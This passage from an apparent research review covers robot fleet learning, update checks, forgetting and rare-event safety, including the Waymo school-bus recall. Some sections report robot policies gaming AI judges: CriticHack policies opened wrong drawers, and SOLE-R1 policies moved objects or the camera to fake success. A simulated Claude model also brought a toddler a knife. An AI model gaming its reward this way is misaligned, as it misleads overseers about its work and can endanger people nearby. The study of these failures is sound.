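The first term is the reward over the next n steps, and the other two give the change in value. RECAP uses n = 50 during practice, and 50 steps cover one second of movement.

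Suppose the robot is reaching for the portafilter and the value model predicts that the coffee will take another 8,000 steps, so V is −8,000. The next 50 steps subtract 50 points. If the robot gets a good grip and V rises to −7,900, the advantage is −50 − 7,900 + 8,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it grips at a bad angle and V falls to −8,150, the advantage is −200. An advantage of zero means that the robot progressed exactly as predicted over those 50 steps.

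The training program then adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. According to the first version of *π\*0.6* (2025), the researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robots' attempts counted as positive. The policy learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is working, the policy's input always includes the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

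This lets the policy train on bad actions without learning to repeat them. Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on the same laundry data with a method that gives poor actions little weight. That policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

RECAP gives every human correction the positive label, whatever the value model estimates. This is a simplification, since operators vary in skill and taking over can disrupt the task. RECAP may also share LWD's problem with the tipped kettle, because its value model learns from attempts that an operator rescued.

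### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The last column of the table compares the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Requirement for success | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds, without a serious mistake such as a spill | More than doubled |
| Button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | More than doubled |
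| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Rose by about 50% over two rounds |
| Cardboard box | Assembled and stacked within 600 seconds | Fell after one round, doubled after two |

The failure rate roughly halved on the espresso and shirt tasks. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the shirts, which the researchers chose because they were among the hardest of the 11 kinds of laundry in the training. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

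The success criteria cover more than whether the robot finished the task. An attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee, so training gives the policy some incentive to avoid spills. But if the robot splashes someone and still serves the espresso on time, the label depends on whether the person marking the attempt considers the splash a serious mistake.

RECAP can also fix a specific fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The researchers attribute this entirely to the robot's own practice, although an appendix to the 2025 version also lists several hundred corrected attempts for the experiment.

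In longer runs, the robot made espresso drinks continuously for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Physical Intelligence reports that it folded 50 different items there, and that it assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but the success rates come from separate trials. Those rates measure how well a robot can master one job in one place, because the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and generally tested it in the setting where its robots had practised.

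### How ROBO-COP checks an update

Retraining can make a robot worse, as the slower box assembly after the first round shows. ROBO-COP, which researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA released in October 2026, is designed to catch bad updates before adopting them.

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, a language model directs the robot by writing short programs that call either a vision-language-action policy or scripted movements. After each episode, one AI judge reads the program's logs and another looks at video frames. They divide the episode into skills and keep the ones that worked, so if the robot picks up a cup but drops it beside the bin, the episode still provides a usable example of picking up a cup.

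A language model also decides whether training is worthwhile. It can't request training until at least 30 episodes have produced usable skills. The robot then tries out the new policy for up to 25 episodes of its normal work, with the old policy available as a fallback. To be adopted, the new policy must satisfy

s ≥ b − 0.1, and cₖ ≥ oₖ − 0.1 for each skill k.

Here s is the robot's success rate during the trial, and b is its recent success rate with the old policy. The second condition compares how often the new policy (cₖ) and the old one (oₖ) complete each skill that earlier updates added, if there is enough data on that skill. Another language model checks whether the new policy can perform the skills it was trained for.

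In simulation, ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 new policies. Over ten tasks, it succeeded in 73.8% of held-out tests, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy. A version that retrained every 30 episodes and adopted every new policy succeeded in only 65.8%.

The results for individual tasks are less reassuring. ROBO-COP adopted updates on six tasks and ended up below the frozen system on three of them. When moving bananas out of a bin, for example, it succeeded in 72% of tests, compared with 90% for the frozen system. The updates may not have caused the difference, because the two systems had also built up different memories. ROBO-COP's largest lead was in sorting blocks, where the frozen system fell from 61% during its learning episodes to 6% in the held-out tests. The frozen system's weights had not changed, but it began the tests with its memory from the end of those episodes,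 when it was already doing badly. Without this task, ROBO-COP's average lead shrinks from 9 points to 4.

The adoption check is also fairly easy to pass by luck. Suppose the old policy succeeds 70% of the time and a new one only 50%. The new policy needs at least 15 successes in 25 episodes to meet the first condition, and it has about a 21% chance of getting them if the episodes are independent. With the 10-episode trials that the researchers used on real robots, the chance of meeting the condition rises to about 38%. The other conditions should catch some of these bad updates, but a company would want a longer trial before releasing a policy to a whole fleet.

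On real robots, ROBO-COP adopted an update on one task and succeeded in 14 of 20 tests, compared with 7 for the frozen system. On a second task, it rejected an update and performed the same as the frozen system. On a third, it decided not to train. When the researchers trained a policy for that task anyway and used it without a check, it succeeded in 4 of 20 tests, compared with 8 for the frozen system. This fits the case for caution, but a difference of four successes in so few tests could easily be due to chance.

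Updating a policy can also make a robot's memory out of date. The robot may have noted that it should use scripted movements to grasp a block because the old policy kept dropping it. If it keeps following that advice, it will never find out that the new policy can grasp the block. ROBO-COP therefore marks such notes as unverified after each decision to adopt or reject a policy.

### Online updating and offline retraining compared

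The clearest advantage of online updating is speed. In the LWD experiments, a finished episode could affect every robot's policy within minutes. RECAP first needs several hundred episodes, and each round of retraining then takes about 200 hours of processor time on average, or roughly a day on eight of the high-end chips Physical Intelligence used. Until retraining finishes, the robots may keep making the same mistake.

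*SOP* argues that the delay also makes human corrections less effective, because a correction is most useful to the version of the policy that made the mistake, and a later version may make different mistakes. The paper reports that RECAP did better on its online system than in the batch version.

Offline retraining lets testers try a new version in simulation or on a robot behind a barrier before anyone else encounters it. With online updates, the first people to see a change may be those working next to the robot. But retraining in batches doesn't guarantee a safe trial. ROBO-COP tries its new policies during the robot's normal work, so people nearby may encounter a policy that the system later rejects.

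Testers can learn more about a version that stays the same for a month than about one that changes every few minutes. In either case, an operator can restore the old weights if somebody has saved them. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones is harder. RECAP starts each round from the original pre-trained weights, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. If somebody discovers 20 wrongly marked attempts, the researchers can delete them and train again from those original weights, which the bad attempts never affected. An online learner that builds each version on the last would have to return to a version from before the first bad recording and repeat all the training since.

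A bad lesson can reach many robots with either method. LWD sends the same policy to all its robots. An offline release might reach a much larger fleet, but a company can install it on a few machines first and watch for problems. If each robot learned separately, its lessons, good or bad, would not spread to the others.

Both kinds of learning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that older skills depend on. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 on five tasks for a real robot arm, one after another. After training on all five without revisiting old data, the policy scored 20 out of 100 on the first task and 0 on the second. Policies trained on only one task scored 100 on the first and 97.5 on the second.

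Replaying old examples alongside the new ones almost eliminated the problem. It raised the average score over all five tasks from 31.4 to 97.2, and even storing only 2% of the recorded episodes preserved old skills well. But when the training program drew only 5% of its training batches from old data, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points.

Some researchers find less forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pre-trained models naturally resist it, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) makes a similar case for models that learn new tasks by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues object that such studies rely on simulated tasks, which resemble one another and may overlap with the pre-training data. Their own results come from models trained to copy demonstrations, so they don't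 rule out that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

Online learners can use replay too, and both SOP and LWD do. Replay protects only skills that somebody has recorded, and a company will notice that a system has forgotten a skill only if it tests that skill. Offline retraining allows more time for those tests.

### A matter of degree

LWD also trains away from the robots, on cloud servers. It differs from the slower methods mainly in how often a new version comes out and what happens before robots rely on it.

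| System | When it produces a new version | What happens before robots rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| LWD | Every 50 training steps | The robot finishes its current episode |
| ROBO-COP | After at least 30 useful episodes | A trial of up to 25 episodes |
| RECAP | After several hundred episodes | Whatever tests the operator chooses |

A developer can move a system along this scale without changing its learning method. The 2025 version of the RECAP paper describes retraining in batches as a choice of convenience and suggests a fully online version as future work. AGIBOT could give its robots most of the protection of offline retraining by testing each LWD policy for a day before installing it, while Physical Intelligence's robots would lose most of that protection if the company retrained every hour and installed the result automatically.

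A safety inspector should therefore ask what tests a new version has to pass, how long they take and who can stop the release, even if the company calls its method "offline".

### The dispute over real-world practice

All of these systems learn from robots doing real tasks. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects a different approach to succeed, in which developers first train models to imitate people on a large scale, then improve them by reinforcement learning in simulations based on the real world, and then transfer them back to real robots.

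Vedder bases much of this on the history of language models. Models that only imitated text were often confidently wrong. They became more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. Robot models have a similar reliability problem, and Vedder thinks it is unworkable for people to correct a robot through every new task.

Simulation also has commercial backing. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs announced that it had acquired SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many simulated variations. World Labs argues that this will reveal failures earlier and reduce expensive experiments on hardware.

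Fleet-learning researchers argue that fixed datasets will always leave gaps. According to *SOP*, these gaps make compounding errors inevitable for a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations. Physical Intelligence thinks robots' own experience could become their largest source of training data. Both groups have products or research programmes that depend on these claims being right.

In RECAP, adding practice more than doubled the robot's output on two tasks, which is strong evidence that imitation alone is not enough, but Vedder agrees with that. RECAP compares real practice with demonstrations and with other ways of learning from the same real data, and LWD's main comparisons are similar. Testing Vedder's claim would require a comparison with the same model given a similar budget for practice in a good simulation of the workplace, and neither RECAP nor LWD reports one.

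Simulation has a better record for walking than for delicate handling. Kumar and colleagues trained RMA entirely in simulation, and it worked on real mud and oil. When a robot handles objects, small errors in position and contact often affect whether it succeeds. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports tests of a policy trained in simulation to pick up objects. When the real table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%.

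The remedy in that experiment, however, was a gripper that gives way slightly on contact, not real-world learning. With the same training, it raised the lifting rate to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%. Some failures that seem to call for more practice may be easier to fix with a softer gripper.

Current methods for real-world practice also limit what a robot can discover. ROBO-COP can learn only skills that its policy or scripts already perform at least in part, and RECAP depends on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions. Simulation would let a robot try much stranger movements without putting anyone at risk.

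Real experience may matter most for finding out what a robot needs to practise. In Physical Intelligence's box-assembly task, flattened boxes sometimes stuck together, so the robot picked up several and had to put the extras back. The designer of a simulation could easily leave out sticky cardboard. Once a robot has encountered this problem, engineers can try to add it to the simulation, but the robot can practise there only if they model the sticking well enough.

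## What rare events teach, and what they fail to teach

Sticky cardboard is common enough that a robot assembling boxes will soon encounter it. The events that matter most for safety may happen only once in thousands or millions of attempts, so a robot could work for years without seeing one. When one does happen, the robot has only a single example to learn from and can easily learn the wrong lesson.

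### Rare for one car, routine for a fleet

An event is rare for a learner that has few or no examples of it. This depends on the learner's exposure, meaning the number of miles, movements or hours in which the event could have happened, so the same event can be rare for one car but not for a fleet. If a kind of near-collision happens once per 10 million miles, a car that drives 15,000 miles a year encounters it about once in 670 years. A fleet that drives 180 million miles a year encounters it about 18 times a year.

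Small error rates add up quickly in a busy machine. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes daily. That robot would make a one-in-a-million mistake about once every 100 days, but a thousand such robots would together make it about ten times a day.

A clean record can't prove that an event never happens, but it does limit how often the event can plausibly happen. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

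(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A robot that has served 300 cups of tea without a spill could therefore still have a spill rate of 1%. To show that a type of near-collision happens less than once per 10 million miles, testers would need 30 million miles without one, which would take a single car 2,000 years and a fleet of 12,000 such cars two months. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, puts the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. These figures hold only if the software and the roads stay the same throughout.

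### The curse of rarity

A fleet that drives further records more rare events, but also far more ordinary driving. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that safety-critical events make up so little of the data that a neural network has trouble learning from them. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer such events. Standard methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one, but the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to one.

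The difficulty arises because the training program averages the changes from many examples, then adjusts the weights by that average. Suppose each example alone would move one weight up or down by 1. Ordinary examples do this at random, so they cancel out in the long run. One example in a million is safety-critical, and these would always move the weight up, so the correct average is one millionth upward.

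With n examples, the noise in the average is about 1/√n, so the program would need a trillion examples before the signal was as large as the noise. If it could set the ordinary examples' contributions to zero, the noise would shrink to about 0.001/√n, and a million examples would be enough, which is just enough to contain one critical example on average.

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If a fraction P of the data is safety-critical, they define the rarity as r = −log₁₀ P and show that

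variance with all the data ≥ 10ʳ × variance with ordinary data set to zero.

Events that are ten times as rare make the variance at least ten times as large. The paper calls this exponential growth with rarity, but only because it measures rarity as a logarithm. The proof also assumes that ordinary data contributes nothing on average and that critical examples don't require larger changes to the network than ordinary ones. The second assumption is most plausible early in training. Later, a crash that the network predicts badly might require an unusually large change, which would make it easier to learn from.

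### Too cautious or too bold

Even a learner with only two actions can go wrong in opposite ways. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 1.5 nine times in ten and −3 one time in ten, so its average reward is slightly better, at 1.05. The learner knows the safe action's reward, starts with the other action, and switches permanently if that action's average reward so far falls below 1.

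If the first bad result comes on try k, the average at that point is 1.5 − 4.5/k, which is below 1 for any k up to 8. The chance of a bad result in the first eight tries is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so more than half of learners abandon the better action within eight tries. Others abandon it after later runs of bad luck, and if the learners continue indefinitely, eight in nine eventually give it up.

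Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They used it to explain why people and organisations avoid risky or unfamiliar options, but it applies to any learner that repeats what has worked. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that overrates an action keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while one that underrates an action stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. Some bias remains even if the learner uses the action less often instead of stopping entirely. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe a related trap in what learners pay attention to.

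For a robot, this error often only wastes time, but it affects safety when the abandoned action was the safer one. An arm that drops a carton on its first two-handed lift might go back to using one hand permanently, even if it would drop fewer cartons overall with two. Waiting for more evidence helps, but a learner that tried the better action 100 times before deciding would still reject it about 30% of the time. Denrell and March point out that slower learning also makes the learner persist longer with actions that really are bad.

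Suppose an action usually gives a reward of 1.2, but one time in a thousand it gives −1,000. Its average reward is about 0.2, so the safe action is much better. But after 500 tries, about 61% of learners (0.999⁵⁰⁰) will not have seen the −1,000. Their running average is 1.2, so they prefer the dangerous action, and every further success seems to confirm that choice.

The dangerous action would be worth choosing only if the disaster happened less than about once in 5,000 tries. By the rule of three, a learner would need 15,000 tries without a disaster to establish that. It would also have to know how bad a disaster would be before having one, or it would have no reason to wait for that evidence.

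Pooling experience helps much more with this error. If 100 robots learn separately, each will probably continue until it has its own disaster, whereas a fleet that shares results promptly will almost always stop after the first. This is a strong argument for fleet learning, provided the training data records how bad the event was. LWD scores a disaster 0, like any other failure, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster lowers an action's value by at most 0.001. Wang and colleagues designed LWD's value estimates to preserve rare successes that an average would hide, but they describe no equivalent for rare disasters.

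### Blaming the wrong cause

A learner that notices a disaster still has to work out what caused it. When a robot arm drops a carton, its gripper pads may be worn, the carton may be a new type, the sun may be shining on the camera and a worker may be standing nearby. Any of these could explain the drop, and the learner can't tell which from one accident.

Suppose 20 conditions might matter, each is present half the time, and one is the true cause. The first accident narrows the list to the true cause and, on average, nine or ten false ones. Each further accident eliminates about half of the remaining false causes, so it takes around five accidents to single out the true one. This calculation is optimistic because real accidents often need several conditions at once. A fleet that has 18 such accidents a year could collect five in a few months, while a single machine probably never would.

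Ordinary successes can narrow the list of possible causes. If the arm has lifted thousands of cartons in bright sunlight, sunlight alone is an unlikely cause. Near misses help more, because they show what happens when something prevents an accident. Liu and Feng's preprint argues that this is why crash recordings alone are not enough to train on. It adds that a crash recording may contain little relevant information until another road user does something dangerous, so a learner should not treat the whole recording as part of the accident.

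A robot often has too little information to make these distinctions. Zhou and colleagues observe that failures are hard to diagnose because the robot records only partial, noisy traces of what happened, and they name causal attribution as a research priority. LWD has a further difficulty because its only label comes at the end of an episode, and the critic needs many updates to trace a failure back to earlier movements. If the robot spoiled the tea two minutes before the end, training on a single recording may lower the critic's scores for the final movements more than for the one that caused the problem.

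### Losing the lesson

Robots can also forget correct lessons. Training can erode any skill it stops covering, but lessons about dangers are especially vulnerable because a robot that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting examples of it.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a simple game to show that a learner can return to a mistake it had learned to avoid. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The learner, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action (a deep Q-network), quickly learned to turn back before the edge. As training continued, it drifted into going uphill every time and fell again. In a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a cart, the same kind of learner kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

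The replay buffer explains much of this. Many buffers delete their oldest entries, so recordings of falls eventually disappear. A severe penalty for falling doesn't help once the buffer contains no falls. Keeping every recording only delays the problem, because accidents become an ever smaller share of the total. For example, a two-second accident would make up about one part in 108,000 of LWD's 60 robot-hours of new experience. Another 60 robot-hours without an accident would halve that share.

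### Successes that never happened

In the cases so far, the learner knew when something went wrong. Increasingly, an AI model judges this from camera images, because people can't watch every attempt. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it above the towel, and only two points out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

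*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Its measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where it depended on physical contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success. More reasoning did not remove this bias, and the models tended to reason longest when they were wrong.

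This level of accuracy is especially unhelpful when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and a judge correctly identifies 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. It will catch about eight of the failures but also mark about 228 successes as failures, so only about 3% of the attempts it marks as failures will be real failures.

*TOPReward* (2026) reports a better result, scoring 0.965 on 279 attempts, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a newer model that checks continuous video to catch spills and slips. Navasardyan and colleagues did not include that model, which might well beat their 0.77.

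However, a good average score can hide a serious weakness. Robometer, a network that rates robot attempts from images, scored 0.930 on the same 279 attempts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. A developer watching only the success rate would have thought the training was working.

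The researchers then ran several of the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Opening the wrong drawer could become more common even if Robometer scored it no higher than opening the right one. Most early failures made little progress and got low scores, while opening any drawer got a high one. Training weights each outcome's frequency roughly by exp(score/λ), much as in LWD. As an illustration, suppose the policy opens the right drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%. Both outcomes score 0.8, everything else scores 0.1, and λ is 0.5. The formula then raises the right drawer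 to 35% and the wrong drawer to 29%, while attempts that open neither become less common.

A policy can also learn to create misleading evidence. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots that learned entirely from an AI model's judgments of their progress. When GPT-5 or Gemini models judged progress, many of the failed policies reliably scored high but almost never completed the task. Some policies learned to move objects or the camera into positions that led the model to confidently judge the task a success.

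### Events that people stage

People near a robot can also teach it false lessons, deliberately or by accident. A child might repeatedly block a delivery robot for fun, or somebody might pretend to fall in front of it. Even if the sensors record these events accurately, the learning system could wrongly treat them as typical, or attribute them to the place or time of day rather than to the person who caused them.

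Luo and colleagues provide evidence that the arrangement of a scene can change what a robot learns. In another simulated task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would mislead the policy. They used the same training method and the same reward model, Robometer, in all three. Training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked and eliminated the mistake in the other two.

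The decoy was present throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that a passer-by could do this in an afternoon. A few staged events would have little effect on a common skill learned from thousands of genuine examples. They could affect a robot's response to a rare event much more. If a fleet had three recordings of people falling and two were pranks, it would learn a distorted lesson. In the hot stove example, a single staged failure in the first eight tries is enough to make the learner give up the better action.

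### Replaying rare cases more often

Replaying rare events more often may not keep their lessons from getting lost among ordinary experience. Lipton and colleagues drew extra training examples from catastrophes, and this did no better than the ordinary method. They concluded that the learner needed examples of the danger zone leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

Liu and Feng are more hopeful about training on rare-event data, and they cite their own earlier work as a step towards it. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, reports that removing information irrelevant to safety let researchers train virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations on a test track. This made testing thousands of times faster. But the virtual vehicles learned to challenge a self-driving car, so the result doesn't show that the car itself would learn to drive more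 safely from the same kind of data.

Replaying rare cases also makes them look common. The action that usually earns a reward of 1.2, but −1,000 one time in a thousand, has an average reward of about 0.2. If half of the training examples are disasters, that average appears to be about −499. This doesn't change the decision here, but a robot trained this way could also reject actions whose risk is negligible. The training program can correct the distortion by weighting each disaster by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary result by 0.999/0.5, or 1.998, which brings the average back to about 0.2.

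The correction requires knowing how often the disaster really happens. One disaster in 1,000 tries is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, at 95% confidence. The action is worth choosing if the true rate is near the low end of that range, but it is a terrible choice near the high end. Replay can keep the example in training, but it can't determine how much weight the learner should give it.

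Replaying rare cases more often also helps only if the cases are genuine. In the example, the judge that correctly identified 77% of both successes and failures was wrong about 97% of the attempts it labeled as failures. Replaying those attempts more often would mostly teach the robot to avoid actions that had worked. Staged events would also have more influence on what the robot learns if they were replayed more often, so a person should probably check each rare case before the program replays it thousands of times.

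### Learned danger signals

Lipton and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which a second network learns to recognise approaching danger. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the last few situations before it into a separate danger buffer and never deletes them. This is practical because catastrophes are infrequent. It puts the earlier situations into a safe buffer, then trains the "fear model" F on equal numbers from both. The main learner aims for the value

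y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the immediate reward, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, s′. F(s′) runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly the learner avoids apparent danger.

On the hill, learners with a fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts. The method also raised scores in three Atari games. In one of them, Seaquest, the learner still lost lives about as often as before, so it may have taken the same risks for a higher reward.

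The fear model had to warn early enough to be useful. When the researchers trained it on only the last five moves before a failure in the pole-balancing exercise, it sometimes predicted danger only when the pole was already certain to fall, so they extended the window to 20 moves. Designers of a robot that works near people would have to make a similar choice for each kind of accident, since a tilting kettle gives less warning than a person walking slowly toward a moving arm.

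The method assumes that somebody can identify catastrophes afterward and that the best policy rarely goes near them. The researchers proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, fear lowers the average reward by no more than λε. They set λ to 40 on the hill, so with ε at 1% the proof only limits the loss to 0.4, a large part of the possible reward. A tea-making robot has to handle boiling water on every run, so its ε would be much higher, and it might learn to avoid making tea.

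The fear model also needs catastrophes to actually happen so that it can learn from them, which does no harm in a video game. Because danger makes up half of its training examples, its output overstates the probability of danger when danger is rare. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, find that existing danger predictors tend to be either too cautious or prone to missing critical events. They try to reduce both errors by training in stages, using data with a higher share of rare events at each stage.

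Later researchers have kept the idea of artificial fear. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on the biology of fear and uses memories of earlier interactions to estimate how afraid a learner should be. Other systems do not need accidents to learn from. Navasardyan and colleagues explain that many detectors that monitor a robot's internal signals set their alarm threshold using only successful runs, then raise an alarm when a run looks too different. This approach assumes that danger looks unusual and that unusual things are dangerous. Detectors that read the policy's internal signals become less accurate when the lighting changes, the scene is cluttered or somebody rewords the instruction.

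### Learning from other people's accidents

A robot could also learn from accidents that have already happened to people. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Their ASIMOV benchmark draws partly on injury reports from American hospitals. A language model turns each report into a short scene and several possible instructions, and the AI system being tested has to identify which instructions are undesirable. In one scene, a school caretaker has just mopped a hallway, and students are about to change classes. One instruction is to put up warning signs, and another is to leave without putting them up.

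The injury part of the training data contains about 362,000 scenes and 2.3 million instructions. The researchers also used models to write rules of behaviour from their data. They call sets of these rules robot constitutions and place them in a model's prompt. With the best constitution, the model's answers matched the benchmark's preferred answers 84.3% of the time. Because the rules are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed, a person can read a rule and delete it if it is wrong. This is much harder with a lesson that reinforcement learning has spread across millions of weights.

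*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to video and physical limits. The paper argues against waiting to learn from accidents that robots cause, because the data would be scarce and the harm to people enormous. It uses injury records from a surveillance system that covers about 100 hospitals and adds roughly 500,000 injuries a year. A robot fleet could not responsibly gather such experience itself.

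In ASIMOV-2.0, models applied such knowledge unevenly. Three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average, but the best model was right only 74% of the time about whether an action was safe. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. When models were told a robot's physical limits, such as the most it could lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture, they violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Further training on such limits helped considerably. Google DeepMind (2026) has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's reasoning model deals with uncertainty.

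Hospital records have gaps that better models won't fill. They cover only injuries serious enough for a hospital visit, so they leave out near misses. They contain little about accidents peculiar to robots, such as an arm that keeps pushing because its force sensor has failed. They also don't record how often people do something safely, so a robot can learn from thousands of reports of people falling off chairs that standing on a chair is dangerous, but not how dangerous it is.

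This approach also assumes that a model which recognises a danger in writing will avoid it when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. They attribute the difference largely to models failing to understand their surroundings. More reports of knife injuries would do little to help a robot that doesn't realise it is holding a knife or that the person in front of it is a toddler.

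## Retraining robotaxis on events they seldom meet

Robotaxis are a good test of whether a company can retrain a machine to handle dangerous events it rarely meets. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by October 2025. Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA, so outsiders can follow what happened after some failures.

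### From a logged event to a software release

In December 2025, Waymo described how it retrains the driving model for its whole fleet offline. An AI model called the Critic searches recordings from the cars for poor driving. Waymo then generates better responses to those situations, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in a simulator before releasing it.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, describes how the company changed its software after its cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events, found a cause and changed the software. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change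 early, as a hotfix. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December a separate committee, the Safety Board, decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall didn't take any off the road.

The whole process took eight weeks, much longer than an LWD update, but it included a validation step.

An earlier update, dated 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September, had caused the fault by changing how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

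Waymo has not published whether the fix was new training data, new rules or both. The recall report explains only that the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. A programmer could do this with a rule that forbids moving while a bus's stop arm is out, which would apply whenever the car detects the arm. Retraining a network on more examples could also work, but the improvement might be limited to buses and streets like those in the examples. The validation tests and the standard for passing them aren't public either, so outsiders have to judge the fix by how the cars behaved afterward.

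### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to the children. The problem became public when a local television station broadcast a video of this, as WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's first known case is also dated 22 September, but its description differs, so it may have involved a different car.

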